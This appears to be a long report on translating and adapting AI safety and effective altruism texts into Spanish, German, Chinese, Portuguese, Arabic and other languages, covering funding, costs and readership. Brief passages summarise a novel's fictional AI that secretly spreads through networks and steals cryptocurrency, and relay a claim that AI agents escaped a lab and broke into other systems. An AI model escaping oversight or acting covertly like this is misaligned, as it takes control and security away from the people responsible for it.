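Ediciones Destino found its own endorsements for the Spanish edition, *Si alguien la crea, todos moriremos* (2026). The publisher's sheet first carried only a description, but a version dated 24 April added praise in Spanish, including from the journalist Marta Peirano, who found the book very interesting even for people who reject its conclusion. Another endorser thought Yudkowsky and Soares were wrong to predict human extinction but right about the challenge. A Spanish reader who has never heard of either author may trust a sceptical Spanish journalist more than an enthusiastic American.

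The authors give up some control over how their book is presented in return. In its description, Ediciones Destino calls for a brake on the race to superintelligence but ends by urging people to act now so that AI becomes an ally and not a threat. That message is milder than MIRI's demand for a worldwide halt, and many people will read the description without opening the book.

A local edition also gives the local press a reason to write about the argument again. *Maschine gegen Mensch* (Linß, 2026), a review for the German Catholic news agency KNA, appeared a year after the English edition but treated the book as new. It explains the book's fictional AI, Sable, which spreads secretly through company networks and steals cryptocurrency to pay for chips. Linß suspected that AI companies were mainly serving their own interests in the public debate, but found the book's reasoning plausible and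 agreed that alignment was unsolved. The German translation project of 2022 had hoped for serious press summaries like this one.

### Long documents that are free online

*AI 2027* has no foreign publishers to pay for translations. Tlön's home page still lists its Spanish, French and Italian translations as in preparation. The delay matters more than it would for a general introduction because the scenario describes particular years, and readers will soon be comparing it with events instead of using it as a warning.

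A work like *AI 2027* could be published in several languages at once. Translators could get the draft a few weeks before publication, or a model could translate it and a paid reader for each language could check the result. Authors usually edit until the last day, so the translations would need late changes too. Even so, this would be easier than asking for volunteers after the publicity has died down.

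The case for an official translation is stronger for the *International AI Safety Report* than for almost anything else in the field. The report grew out of the 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in England, and more than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026). Twenty-nine countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, each nominated a member of its advisory panel. Bengio's page for the report lists no official translations, though some may exist elsewhere.

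The panel could help with the hardest step in translation, finding a reviewer who knows the subject. The countries' nominees have already discussed the text in detail, and most presumably speak their country's language. A translator of an 80,000 Hours article has no such reviewers. However, the report summarises the current evidence, so each new edition makes a translation of the previous one less useful. Translating a summary of each edition for officials may be more realistic than translating the whole report once.

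### Books and newsletters in Chinese

Chinese readers have had books on AI risk for years. Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* is available in Mandarin, as are *Life 3.0* by the physicist Max Tegmark and *The Precipice*, in which the philosopher Toby Ord discusses AI among other threats to humanity's survival.

The Mandarin edition of *Human Compatible* had unusually good support. In 2021 Huang Tiejun, a scientist who advises the Chinese government on AI strategy, endorsed it together with the chairperson of the Beijing Academy of AI, one of the country's top laboratories. Zhang Hongjiang also discussed the book with Russell at a major Chinese AI conference. Also in 2021, Huang and a fellow adviser, Gao Wen, wrote an article with colleagues on the risks of artificial general intelligence, drawing on Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and citing *Life 3.0*. These scientists could probably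 have read the books in English, but a Mandarin edition gave them something to recommend to students and officials. Their support may have persuaded more people to take the book seriously than advertising would have.

The *Alignment Newsletter*, which Rohin Shah started, summarised new work in the field for researchers who needed something more current than books. Xiaohu Zhu organised a Chinese version, and the translations later appeared on the newsletter's English website alongside the originals. A newsletter suits a small translation team because each issue is short and never needs updating.

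People disagreed about what else to translate into Chinese. One proposal started with general introductions to effective altruism, the main ideas of 80,000 Hours and *The Precipice*. A forum user wanted to translate the alignment course first, arguing that the proposal required too many steps of readers, from wanting to do good, to liking the ideas of effective altruism, to caring about AI alignment. Starting with the course makes sense for computer science students, who may care about how AI systems go wrong but have no interest in a foreign movement. Another participant pointed out that censors might block the material. That risk is also easier to avoid with a technical text.

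*AI 2027* reached China mainly through journalists. The technology outlet New Intelligence Era (新智元) published a long article on 4 April 2025, soon after the scenario came out, and the news sites Sina Finance and The Paper carried the article. Its headline described a doomsday timeline in which humans become "NPCs", the background characters in a video game. Chinese articles frequently linked to the English original, so their writers seem to have worked directly from it. A search of the Chinese coverage found only one full translation, which was made with Gemini 2.5 and had very few readers.

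The journalists were much faster than any careful translator, and they had an audience. But readers of that headline would not have known that *AI 2027* also has an ending in which people keep control. A full translation is useful even if few people read it, as long as the next journalist can find it.

### Keeping translations current

Volunteers have translated 80,000 Hours articles into eight languages. In *Translations of our content*, 80,000 Hours warns that it often updates its main articles and that some translations may not reflect the changes. On its list, two Spanish chapters of the career guide follow the 2017 version, and the German article on preventing an AI catastrophe dates from March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4.

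A date like this is easy to add and helps readers judge how much to trust the page. An Italian translation of the movement's standard introduction similarly opens with a note that it is based on an earlier version. Many of the other articles on the 80,000 Hours list have no date, so a Portuguese reader can't tell from the list whether the article on AI is as old as the German one.

Some organisations support fewer languages instead. Code.org, which makes computing and AI courses for schools, chose to focus on about 30 languages so that it could update them faster. It stopped supporting eight others for its basic computing course, including Urdu and Vietnamese, which each have tens of millions of speakers. If a large organisation can't keep a course current in Vietnamese, a few volunteers probably can't either. Vietnamese was also one of the three languages Open Philanthropy most wanted to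 fund in 2023, so the languages hardest to maintain may be those with the least other material.

Code.org also translates only certain yearly versions of its courses. A teacher whose language is missing from the latest version can switch to an earlier one. The material is older, but its lessons are consistent with each other, whereas a course that volunteers update one page at a time may explain the same thing in two different ways.

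PauseAI has gone furthest toward automatic localization. According to its instructions, once someone approves an article for its website, the system publishes and localizes it automatically. PauseAI says the system can use language models to generate text suited to each language and region, so the translations should never be far behind the English. PauseAI advises people who make substantial changes to prominent text to consider checking the translations first, but it doesn't require this, so bad translations of a slogan could go live in every language on the same day.

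A compromise would be for software to detect and translate the paragraphs that have changed and send only those to a reviewer. After an update, a reviewer who has already approved a 5,000-word article would have to read perhaps 200 new words. Somebody would still have to stay with the project after the first translation, which few volunteers have promised to do.

Nobody can update a printed book in this way. In September, a year after the English edition, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) reviewed the events since its publication in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*. By their account, Anthropic had found that one of its models could hack as well as a state's experts, and AI agents had escaped from OpenAI and broken into other companies' systems. German readers were just getting the book, which was written before any of this. The update is in English, so the translated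 websites that MIRI wanted for the supplement would also be the obvious place to bring those readers up to date.

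## How far adaptation goes beyond translation

Even an up-to-date translation keeps the examples, order and assumptions the original author chose for English-speaking readers. Someone preparing AI safety material for another country can keep, explain or replace them.

The following invented passage could come from an English introduction, where it would show how an AI system can hit a target without doing what anyone wanted:

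> Suppose a school district uses an AI system to raise its average SAT score. The system learns to send weak students messages that discourage them from taking the exam, which raises the average without teaching anyone anything.

In Brazil the main university entrance exam is the Enem. A team producing a Portuguese version could change the passage a little or a lot (the wording is in English here):

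| Degree of change | What the Brazilian reader gets |
|---|---|
| Faithful translation | The same three sentences, still about the SAT |
| Translation with local notes | The same sentences, then: "[The SAT is an American university entrance exam, like the Enem.]" |
| Changed selection and order | The same sentences, now on the first page, because the editor has cut two chapters about American AI companies |
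| Changed examples | "Suppose a state education department uses an AI system to raise its average Enem score...", and so on as before |
| Native-language material | "A delivery app in São Paulo uses an AI system to cut its delivery times. The system learns to give most orders to the riders who run red lights." |

Replacing the SAT with the Enem works because both exams are optional. In a country where the exam is compulsory, the swap would ruin the example, because weak students couldn't opt out. Anyone who changes an example has to identify the detail the argument depends on. A translator who keeps every word can also miss that detail, as happened with the A-G-I definition.

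Most translators change as little as they can. One example is *Riesgos Catastróficos de la IA #5* (2023), Jay Muñoz's Spanish translation of the part on rogue AI from a longer overview by the Center for AI Safety. Like the English, it begins by recalling the three dangers covered in earlier parts, which is slightly odd for a reader who arrives from a search engine.

The Portuguese volunteers add words in brackets for readers across the Atlantic, which is a small example of local notes. They follow a rule they know from Wikipedia, so an editor who revises a translation keeps it in the variety of Portuguese it was written in, whether Brazilian or European.

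The Nigerian APEx Programme changes the selection and order of material without translating any of it. It is a free online course for Nigerian and African students, with four core weeks and an optional week on AI basics. The readings come from English sources such as 80,000 Hours, BlueDot Impact and LessWrong, but the first week also covers gaps in African AI governance. Most of the remaining time is spent on ways into the field, and each student leaves with a written plan. This suits students who already read English well and want to know how someone in Lagos could work on AI safety, but it does not help the Hausa speakers Usman wanted to reach.

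The clearest case of changing examples comes from a curriculum on AI in general rather than AI safety. According to AIMS South Africa's *The programme*, 30 universities in countries including Ghana, Kenya and Nigeria will get support through 2028 to teach a localized version of a Google DeepMind curriculum. At the training week described in AIMS South Africa's *Technical AI Lectures*, lecturers practise adapting the examples, datasets and case studies to their own students. They are well placed to do this because they will see in class when an example doesn't work.

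### Keeping the text or starting afresh

The Portuguese volunteers have a rule against altering an author's content or style. The rule is easy to follow because nobody has to decide which changes are harmless. The volunteers' readers live in Africa and Asia as well as in Portugal and Brazil, often in circumstances very different from those in which effective altruism began. To account for this, the volunteers regularly return to ideas that hardly anyone disputes when they choose texts.

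After three months of translating, the German organiser came to nearly the opposite view, that people who know the ideas well should write introductions from scratch in German. The organiser thought translation made more sense for scientific texts such as the 80,000 Hours profiles, and expected original introductions to matter even more outside the West, where readers differ more from the intended readers of the English texts.

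One reason was that people tend to oppose ideas that look foreign. Local examples and links to local ideas can reduce this opposition. The organiser also worried that translations might crowd out local thinking. A new group that spends its time translating has less time to try other ways of presenting the subject, and people who would have reached similar ideas on their own may never develop their own version.

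Todd had made much the same point in 2018 by asking what William MacAskill, one of effective altruism's founders, would have written if he had been Chinese. Many English texts encourage readers to give to charities in Africa, but Todd noted that few people in China give abroad and that the government does not let foreign nonprofits raise money there. Adding a translator's note is not enough when a text's main advice is useless to its readers.

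AI safety introductions mix the two kinds of writing that the German organiser wanted to treat differently. An explanation of how training can give a system the wrong goal is true in any country, so a translator can translate it directly and change only the examples. The part about why readers should care and what they can do depends on local jobs, politics and worries, so someone local could rewrite it.

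A careless adapter may distort the argument, while a faithful translator may produce an accurate text that readers find irrelevant and stop reading. Distortion does more harm to each reader it reaches, but irrelevance is probably more common, and translators seldom hear about it because people who lose interest don't write in. The German organiser had no readers to ask either, so the advice comes from one person's experience of commissioning and editing translations.

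### Starting in French or Spanish

El Mhamdi and Hoang, two researchers at the Swiss university EPFL, wrote *Le fabuleux chantier* (2019), a book on AI safety, in French and planned to work on an English translation afterwards. EPFL's *In a new book, IC scientists draft a roadmap for beneficial AI* (2019) announced an English edition for 2020.

El Mhamdi and Hoang start their book with software that already affects billions of people. YouTube's recommendation system accounts for about 70% of views on the site, and they argue that systems like it already kill people as a side effect of competing for attention, for instance by spreading false claims about vaccines. They also use YouTube to explain why an AI system can be hard to switch off, since anyone who wanted to stop its recommendations would have to convince much of the company's board. Ideas familiar from English introductions, such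 as the orthogonality thesis, come later. The book also covers human-level AI, but they point out that their case for urgency doesn't depend on it.

None of this is particularly French, since English speakers watch YouTube too. Because El Mhamdi and Hoang wrote their own book, they could choose where to begin, which the translator of an English book couldn't have done.

Their working title was "AI kills", with a more cheerful subtitle. They admitted the title was clickbait and expected people to misuse it, but thought a three-minute conversation would satisfy any calm critic. They dropped it after other effective altruists objected.

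The students in Mérida who wrote a beginners' guide in Spanish knew far less about AI, which helped in some ways because they remembered what had confused them. They use the Spanish verb "tokenizar" to show how a language model splits words into pieces. Their examples of everyday AI include the system that announces the next stop on their city's public transport. They advise beginners not to force themselves to learn every formula at the start.

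But the guide contains mistakes. The students write that all AI models share the transformer architecture, the design behind today's chatbots, although many image-recognition systems do not use it. They also describe a "safety layer" inside the model that checks each answer before the user sees it. Some companies run a separate filter on their chatbots' answers, but it isn't part of the transformer, and much of a model's caution comes from its training. A beginner could easily conclude that safety is a component developers have already installed.

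Moss argued that a faithful translation is safer than a locally written text, and the Mérida guide supports his view. El Mhamdi and Hoang could depart from the English literature more safely because they were machine learning researchers. A student group could get some of the same protection by asking a specialist to read its draft.

A text originally written in Spanish can also follow the English literature closely. *Introducción al Riesgo Existencial de Inteligencia Artificial* (David, 2023) covers generality, existential risks, timelines and convergent instrumental goals, which are aims, such as acquiring resources, that would help a system with almost any goal. Although David was studying computer science in Buenos Aires, an English introduction of the time would have covered much the same topics.

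### News in three languages

News is easier to adapt than a textbook because editors have to choose stories every day anyway. In 2026 a graduate of the ML4Good training camp launched a test version of a daily briefing on AI risk in Portuguese, Spanish and English. The software monitors more than 50 sources in the three languages, and Claude or ChatGPT selects, summarises and translates the most relevant stories.

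The lead story changes with the language. Portuguese readers get the story that most affects Portugal, Brazil or Portuguese-speaking Africa, Spanish readers get the one that matters most to the Spanish-speaking world, and English readers get the day's most important development anywhere. Adapting this way takes little effort, and it carries little risk of distortion because no sentence has to depart from its source.

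The same founder is building a weekly companion for readers with no technical background that explains each story through an analogy from popular culture. The analogies are riskier, because comparing a story to a film can make it memorable but inaccurate. The founder does not say whether Brazilian and Mexican readers will get different analogies or the same ones translated. Both projects are at an early stage, and the founder calls them rough around the edges.

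### Arabic and Chinese

Readers who share a language can also live in very different circumstances. *Introducing EA in Arabic* (2024) puts economic output per person at about $88,000 in Qatar and $650 in Yemen. A single Arabic translation has to serve both countries, even though an introduction that tells readers they are rich by world standards makes sense in Qatar and would be absurd in Yemen.

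The Arabic team translated about 647,000 words in six months, including Karnofsky's series on AI. When the website opened, the team was still planning introductory programmes tailored to Arabic speakers. A commenter soon noticed that the site's page of notable people seemed to show only white Americans and Europeans. The organiser replied that these were the movement's leading figures and that this could not be changed. Another commenter pointed out that the page didn't need to show leading figures, and that the effective altruism group in the Philippines shows photographs of its own community. The organiser then agreed that it might be wise to remove the page. Removing it would have been a useful adaptation that required no changes to the translated text.

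EA NYU Abu Dhabi's *Technical AI safety in the United Arab Emirates* has local content but is in English. The group wrote it as an introduction and career guide for people in the country, where English is widely spoken, so it has the same strengths and limits as the Nigerian course.

A much larger Arabic audience may get its introduction to AI from the Egyptian presenter Ahmed El-Ghandour, whose show *Al-Daheeh* has had billions of views. Waya Media's *WideBot & Al-Daheeh Team Up to Simplify AI for MENA Audiences* reports that El-Ghandour and the startup WideBot AI are planning a series that explains language models through stories and practical examples. The announced topics include ethics and jobs but not loss of control. WideBot sells AI to businesses and hopes the series will encourage people to adopt it, so it has little reason to focus on catastrophic risks. An AI safety group with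 Arabic speakers could offer El-Ghandour the kind of advice CeSIA gave French YouTubers.

In China, too, plans for adaptation are easier to find than completed adaptations. *Working on global priorities and outreach in China* mentions people who intended to run culturally appropriate programmes, but the finished work it lists is all translated books.

Few AI safety projects fully adapt a text. Most of those with public accounts of their work either translate faithfully or write something new, as local lecturers do when they design their own courses. Many also change which texts they include, which takes little effort. But none seems to have translated an introduction and systematically replaced its examples, although this would keep an expert's argument while removing American references such as the SAT. This requires someone who knows both the subject and the country, and such a person may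 prefer to write their own introduction.

### Tests from health education

Nobody appears to have compared an adapted AI safety text with a literal translation. The closest test comes from medicine. In *Effects of culture-sensitive adaptation of patient information material on usefulness in migrants* (2016), researchers randomly assigned 435 patients with depression or chronic back pain to receive patient information in either a good standard translation or a version adapted to their culture. The 309 patients with enough data were of Russian, Turkish, Polish or Italian origin.

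Patients at first rated the adapted version slightly more useful, at 65.1 points against 61.4. The researchers tested only for a difference in favour of adaptation and got a p-value of 0.04, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. Testing for a difference in either direction would have given about 0.09. Usefulness ratings did not differ significantly after eight weeks or six months, and the adapted version never improved patients' symptoms significantly more. However, patients who were less immersed in the society around them benefited substantially more from it.

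*Interventions for cancer screening among Chinese Americans* (Lei, Zheng and Lee, 2022) reports similar evidence from a smaller study of 101 women who were overdue for breast screening and attended small group sessions with a culturally tailored video. Within six months, 44% had had a mammogram, and the odds were higher for women who had spent less than a tenth of their lives in the United States. The study had no control group, so the video may not be why the women were screened.

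If the pattern carries over to AI safety, adaptation would do little for a computer science student in São Paulo who spends all day on English-language websites, and more for the student's grandmother. This guess is tentative because these patients were migrants living in another culture, while most readers of a translated introduction live in their own.

The mostly discouraging results of other trials give little guidance on whether to adapt a text or just translate it. *Culturally adapting internet- and mobile-based health promotion interventions* (Balci, Spanhel and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 13 trials with 10,747 participants. Overall, the adapted programmes did not clearly outperform what active control groups received, though three programmes on physical activity did. But most of those control groups did not receive a literal translation. One got a step counter, and another got a Spanish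 website about different health topics. Nine of the 13 adapted programmes had also changed only surface features, such as language and pictures, without dealing with the social and historical influences on people's behaviour.

Research on online mental health programmes has the same gap. *Challenges in implementing cultural adaptations of digital health interventions* (2024) cites a review of 55 studies of adapted programmes, none of which directly compared the adapted version with the original.

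Researchers have compared adapted and standard materials offline, with mixed results. *Cultural adaptations to augment health and mental health services* includes a study of 3,157 children who took either a standard anti-smoking course or a multicultural version. By eighth grade, the two groups did not differ significantly in how many had smoked. In another study, 106 African American women watched videos about HIV. Those whose video had culturally tailored content and presentation got tested significantly more often than those who saw the standard one, although they didn't know significantly more about HIV. An adapted AI safety video might similarly get more people to act without teaching them any more, and a quiz alone wouldn't measure that effect.

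*Cross cultural adaptation and validation of audiovisual educational material* describes a method that a small group could copy. Researchers in Chiapas, Mexico, translated seven videos for arthritis patients from Spanish into Tzotzil, an Indigenous language. Over three versions, they added details that patients would recognise from their own culture, and scores for qualities such as understanding and acceptance rose above 90%. The study had only 31 patients and no group that kept the plain translation, so the researchers couldn't separate the effect of the cultural details from that of ordinary revision. An AI safety translator could still test a draft on a dozen readers in the same way, and would at least learn whether references such as the SAT cause problems for them.

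## Who pays, and what translation costs

Most of the known funding for translating AI safety material has come from Open Philanthropy. According to Longterm Wiki, the grant-maker renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, but it made its known translation grants under the old name.

### Open Philanthropy's programme

The programme began in August 2022 with a call for translators, *Open Phil is seeking bilingual people to help translate web content* (Rose and Waldmann, 2022). The call was open to most languages with over five million speakers and listed 13 that Open Philanthropy was keen on: French, Portuguese, Spanish, Russian, German, Japanese, Korean, Vietnamese, Italian, Polish, Turkish, Persian and Arabic. When a reader expressed surprise that the list included no Indian language, Open Philanthropy replied that it would certainly be interested in Hindi.

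At first, people could apply if they had five hours a week to spare. Open Philanthropy raised the minimum to 20 hours in March 2023 and stopped funding part-time translators that November. By then it had made around 40 grants totaling about $950,000, an average of nearly $24,000.

Open Philanthropy's stated reason was that its staff had too little time. A small grant needs an application, sometimes a paid test, and follow-up, and a large grant doesn't take many times more work. From then on, Open Philanthropy wanted people who would work on translation full-time for at least six months, set up an organisation, and hire and check other translators, rather than applicants who mainly hoped to translate by themselves.

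This makes sense for French or Spanish, where a manager can choose among many translators. It works less well for a language like Hausa, where there may be only one or two people who know both the subject and the language well, and they may already have jobs.

Open Philanthropy's published grants for translation and related work include:

| Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Groups and individuals translating into 15 languages | About $1,766,000 by April 2025 | Texts on effective altruism, existential risk, rationality and related subjects |
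| Tlön | $653,072 | Translating and distributing material on AI safety, catastrophic risks and effective altruism |
| Carreras con Impacto | $189,000 | Mentoring, and online courses in Spanish on catastrophic risks |
| Kurzgesagt | $2,649,936 over two years | New videos, and translations of existing ones |

The first figure comes from Open Philanthropy's *Funding for Effective Altruism-Related Translation Projects*, which had put the total at $1,545,047 in March 2024. The programme therefore grew by about $221,000 over the next 13 months. The only new listed recipient was a Vietnamese group, so at least one of the three languages Open Philanthropy most wanted in 2023 got funding.

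Tlön is not named on the list, but its grant appears on the website of Good Ventures, the foundation that supplies most of Open Philanthropy's money. If the Tlön grant is separate, the two total about $2.4 million. It is unclear how much of this paid for texts on AI safety. For comparison, Open Philanthropy committed about $50 million to AI safety in 2024.

Tlön's grant is about 27 times the average grant from the old programme. It comes to roughly a dollar for each of the 650,000 words Tlön had translated into Spanish by March 2025, many times what a professional translator charges. But comparing Tlön with a translator on price is unfair, because the grant also covers distribution, and Tlön has built software and started libraries in other languages.

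The largest sum went to video, but Open Philanthropy's *Kurzgesagt* page does not separate the cost of translating old videos from the cost of making new ones. Few AI safety channels that wanted German and Spanish versions like Kurzgesagt's could expect a contract this large.

*EA content in French* reports that EA France used one of the smaller grants to pay professionals to translate 16 articles, about 67,000 words in all, and that volunteers reviewed the translations. To choose the translators, EA France paid ten candidates to translate the same 500 words. Three members of its team judged the results without knowing whose they were, and hired the two best translators.

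One of the two translators still turned out to be poor. This translator came from an agency that charged a quarter less than independent translators, but the group then spent longer on editing. If an independent translator charges 8 cents a word, the agency would save the group $20 per 1,000 words, and 40 extra minutes of editing at $30 an hour would cancel that saving.

### Other sources of money

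Manifund, the website where CeSIA sought money for its work with YouTubers, also gives budgets to regrantors, who decide for themselves which projects to fund. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* counts 331 grants from regrantors, worth $5.1 million in total. *Manifund 2025 Regrants* advises regrantors to look for small projects within their own networks that they can fund quickly and that Open Philanthropy doesn't already know about.

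Marques's Portuguese curriculum was close to ideal for this. Araujo had only a small budget and spent almost no time finding Marques, who made the first approach. Araujo wondered whether Spanish would be a better use of the money, but expected Open Philanthropy to support the most widely spoken languages itself.

Regrantors have not regularly funded translation. None of their 146 grants between April 2025 and June 2026 has "translation" in its title. They did fund other outreach, including about $10,000 for a musical about AI safety and $11,000 for a TikTok channel, so perhaps few translators have applied.

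Marques had also applied to the Long-Term Future Fund, which turned him down and suggested Manifund. When he was about 85% finished, he was still waiting to hear from the Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund. Both funds are part of EA Funds, which distributes other people's donations. According to Good Ventures' *EA Funds*, Open Philanthropy contributed $602,000 towards EA Funds' operating expenses in January 2025. That money mainly pays staff, so it doesn't let Open Philanthropy choose the grants, but Open Philanthropy and EA Funds are less independent of each other than they look to an applicant.

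Foreign publishers pay for most book translations, and they can buy the rights before a book has a publication date. Publishers Weekly's *Book Deals* (2025) reported that publishers in Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Spain had done this for *The AGI Chronicles*, by the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose. The book is an account of the race to build artificial general intelligence rather than an introduction to AI safety, but it will probably reach many people who would never look for an introduction.

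A publisher has no reason to pay to translate a course or a free website such as MIRI's online supplement, and it chooses languages based on their book markets.

Governments would be the obvious funders for translating official documents such as the report by Bengio and colleagues, but it is unclear who would pay for a full translation. The cost would be small for a ministry, which may already employ translators.

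### Volunteers and donations

The Portuguese volunteers translated almost 400 posts without a grant. They valued this work at about $64,000, based on a professional rate of 13 euro cents a word. Open Philanthropy approached them about funding, but they all intended to keep working for free and agreed they did not need it.

They were probably right about the translations, which kept appearing even as the team shrank, but a grant might have paid for the coordinator they wanted to handle permissions. Volunteers also choose their own languages. *Free Linguistic Services for High-Impact Organisations* (feijão, 2025) offered free help from a chartered linguist who works in English, Spanish, Portuguese and French. That help would be valuable to any organisation, but these languages already have the most material.

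AISafety.info has found it harder to fund itself through donations. Its 2026 appeal had raised $395 of its $40,000 goal when last recorded. The team normally spends about $12,000 a month and had cut this to $6,000, so the donations would cover only about two days at the reduced rate. The team would like to make translations, but it is unlikely to start while it can barely pay for its English site.

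Ramiro also considered rewarding the best Portuguese translations after they appeared, but notes in *Translations in Brazil* that he would first have to work out the rules. Marques received a small donation of this kind from a Manifund user who wanted to thank him. With a prize, the funder wouldn't have to guess which translations will be good, but translators would have to work for months without knowing whether they would be paid.

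### What the Portuguese curriculum cost

Marques explained how he arrived at his budget. A website for language professionals gave a standard rate of 9 cents a word for translation from English into Portuguese, but many experienced Brazilians charged 6. He assumed that post-editing, in which a person corrects a machine's draft, costs 70% as much. After rounding, this gave 4 to 6 cents a word:

176,920 words × $0.04 = about $7,100

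176,920 words × $0.06 = about $10,600

He received much less. His Manifund profile, under the name Luan-Rafael, shows that he received one donation of $3,000 for the project and withdrew the money. That is 1.7 cents a word, or 42% of his lower estimate. He had expected the work to take two to three months, so the donation came to between $1,000 and $1,500 a month.

The low price was good value for the funder but isn't a guide to what the next curriculum will cost. Marques was already committed to the project and seems to have accepted less than the market rate to finish it. Someone who had to live on the money might have stopped halfway.

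The 17-language trial looks far cheaper, at $45 in total, or about $2.65 per language. The curriculum is longer than the essay in *Translating everything with LLMs*, but even if it needed 20 times as much computing, a Portuguese draft would cost only about $53.

These figures cover different things, though. Marques also started from machine drafts, so nearly all of his budget went to paying a person to correct them. He estimated that a free draft reduced the price of a professional translation by only 30%. Drafts from newer models need less correction, so the discount should now be larger.

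### What is left to pay for

Suppose a Brazilian group wanted to translate the same curriculum today, teach it once to 40 people and update it the following year. In this invented budget, everyone earns $25 an hour:

| Task | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting | A language model does it | $50 |
| Review | 177,000 words at 1,000 an hour | $4,425 |
| Permissions | 64 readings at half an hour each | $800 |
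| Publishing and promotion | 40 hours | $1,000 |
| Teaching | Five groups for eight weeks, four hours a week each | $4,000 |
| Upkeep | Replacing a fifth of the readings | About $1,050 |
| **Total** | | **About $11,300** |

Drafting makes up less than 0.5% of the total, so making it free would save the group very little. The budget is based on fairly quick review. At 500 words an hour, which is still much faster than the professionals in Popov and colleagues' study worked, review alone would cost $8,850.

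Teaching costs almost as much as review, and the group has to pay for it again with each new round. This is one reason so many courses rely on volunteer facilitators. A funder who paid only for the text would cover less than half of what the group needs, and might end up with another translation that nobody uses.

Promotion is also easy to underestimate. Ramiro paid for a search engine specialist, a subscription to a marketing tool and many hours of link editing, and later thought he should have spent more of the money on advertisements.

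Groups may be tempted to save money by cutting review, since readers can't see whether anyone has done it. OKA, an organisation that pays people to translate Wikipedia articles using AI, advertised $397 a month for up to 40 hours a week and expected 5 to 20 articles a week. For someone working the full 40 hours, that is about $2.30 an hour and two to eight hours per article. 404 Media's *AI Translations Are Adding Hallucinations to Wikipedia Articles* describes errors that ended up in the published articles. OKA's founder replied that translators have no fixed quota and that it values quality over speed. Even so, a translator who has two hours for a long article can't check much of it against the original.

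### Depending on one funder

Open Philanthropy's choices have visibly affected which languages get translations. Its list of recipients covers all 13 languages in the original call except Polish, plus Norwegian, Serbian and Hindi. Of the nine languages in which Tlön has a library or is preparing one, only Chinese is missing from that list. The list includes no language that originated in sub-Saharan Africa, although Hausa and Swahili easily pass the threshold of five million speakers.

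Open Philanthropy can only fund people who apply, so this doesn't prove that it neglected those languages. But potential applicants learn what a funder wants from its published list. The call appeared on an English-language forum, where most of its readers were already in contact with the effective altruism movement, so someone like a health worker in Kano was unlikely to see it.

The funder also influenced the choice of texts. Rose and Waldmann expected to suggest specific pieces to successful applicants, based partly on the survey of what had influenced people in the movement. Translators therefore spent much of the money on the movement's classics, including essays on charity and the far future. Someone who wanted to explain AI safety to Brazilian nurses without mentioning effective altruism might have chosen different texts.

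A single main funder can see when two groups are about to translate the same essay, and it can pay for things that no one language group would build, such as Tlön's software. Rose was able to set up a shared spreadsheet because so many translators were already in touch with Open Philanthropy. The drawback is that a staff shortage in one team can end part-time grants in every language at once, as happened in November 2023. Manifund and EA Funds could have filled the gap, but Marques's applications to them led to one small grant, one refusal and a long wait.

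Translators may find it hard to attract new funders because translation is seldom a cause in its own right. Global Voices, an international network of writers and translators, reports in its *Lingua Funding Priorities Policy* that its translation project, Lingua, has rarely won money on its own merits and usually gets it through other parts of the organisation. Funders tend to prefer a specific topic, such as digital rights.

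An AI safety group has a specific topic, so it could ask a foundation that already works on education in Brazil to pay for a course on AI risks, with translation as one line in the budget. Usman similarly proposes that safety organisations pay for translation out of their safety budgets. A group that spends $100,000 on an English report could set aside $5,000 for a reviewer in one other language before it starts writing.

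## Uptake compared with the English originals

The value of this spending depends on how many people read, watch or finish the translated material, and how many of them would have managed with the English originals. Translators have published few figures on the first and almost none on the second.

A fair comparison needs to cover the same work in both languages over the same period, because an older page has had longer to be read. It also needs to account for the size of each potential audience and measure more than page views, since someone who leaves after ten seconds and someone who reads to the end each count as one view.

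In an invented example, an English essay has 50,000 views after five years and its Italian translation has 2,000 after one. The translation has 4% of the original's total views, but 20% of its average views per year. If 20 times as many people can read English as Italian, the translation gets four times as many views per potential reader each year. That advantage could disappear if most of the Italian views came from an advertisement and lasted only a few seconds.

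### Traffic to translated websites

The most detailed figures come from the volunteers who run the Portuguese site, and they cover effective altruism as a whole. In 2022 the site had almost 400 posts and about 25,000 views a year, or a little over 60 per post. Its translation of the 2015 handbook had more than 340 downloads. The volunteers believed it was the most viewed effective altruism site in Portuguese. The language has some 274 million potential readers, so the site got about one view a year for every 11,000 of them.

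Older posts often had more than ten times as many views as new ones. If the volunteers counted all views since publication, part of the gap may only reflect the posts' age. Some of the most popular posts were classics, but others were outdated or amateurish translations. The volunteers thought even these might lead visitors to better pages, and they kept publishing partly so the site would not look abandoned. A group like this would probably do more good by revising its ten most visited pages than by translating ten new ones.

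The nearest English figure is for AISafety.info, which had about 20,000 unique visitors a month in 2023. Its team called this pretty low, because they had not yet promoted the site. The monthly counts add up to 240,000 over a year, almost ten times the Portuguese site's views. The gap is much smaller relative to the number of possible readers. If 1.5 billion people can read English, AISafety.info had 16 visitors per 100,000 possible readers, compared with 9 views per 100,000 for the Portuguese site.

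Neither ratio means much, because the two sites cover different subjects and one figure counts visitors while the other counts views. When someone asked the AISafety.info team how many visitors went on to get involved, the reply included only traffic figures. In a comment on Manifund's *Creating an interactive FAQ to explain existential risk from AI*, Rachel Weinberg asked how long visitors stayed, what kinds of people they were and how the site helped them. These would be good questions to ask about a translated site too.

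Ramiro's Brazilian project attracted less attention than he had hoped, despite the search engine specialist and the long glossary. The site's manager later added another 16,000 words on subtopics to the glossary. By early 2023, Ramiro had about 56,000 words of his own online and had concluded that buying advertisements was probably a better way to get traffic than posting new translations, unless the translation supported a larger project such as the course in Uberlândia. Some people had told him advertisements would be useless. He came to disagree, at least about well-timed campaigns, but did not expect to be sure for several more months.

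A rough calculation supports him. If a 2,000-word article costs $160 to translate and each click on an advertisement costs 10 cents, the same $160 would buy 1,600 visits. At the Portuguese site's average of about 60 views a year, the article would take almost 27 years to get that many. But advertisements need a good page to link to, and visitors who click on one may leave sooner than those who were searching for the subject. A site with nothing on AI safety should translate an article first, while a site with 400 posts should probably promote its best 20.

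Ramiro suspected that reviews of translated books in major newspapers and magazines would work better still, but he was only 47% confident. The German press review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book is the kind of coverage he had in mind. There seem to be no public sales figures by language for that book or for the Mandarin editions of *Human Compatible* and *The Precipice*, so his guess remains untested.

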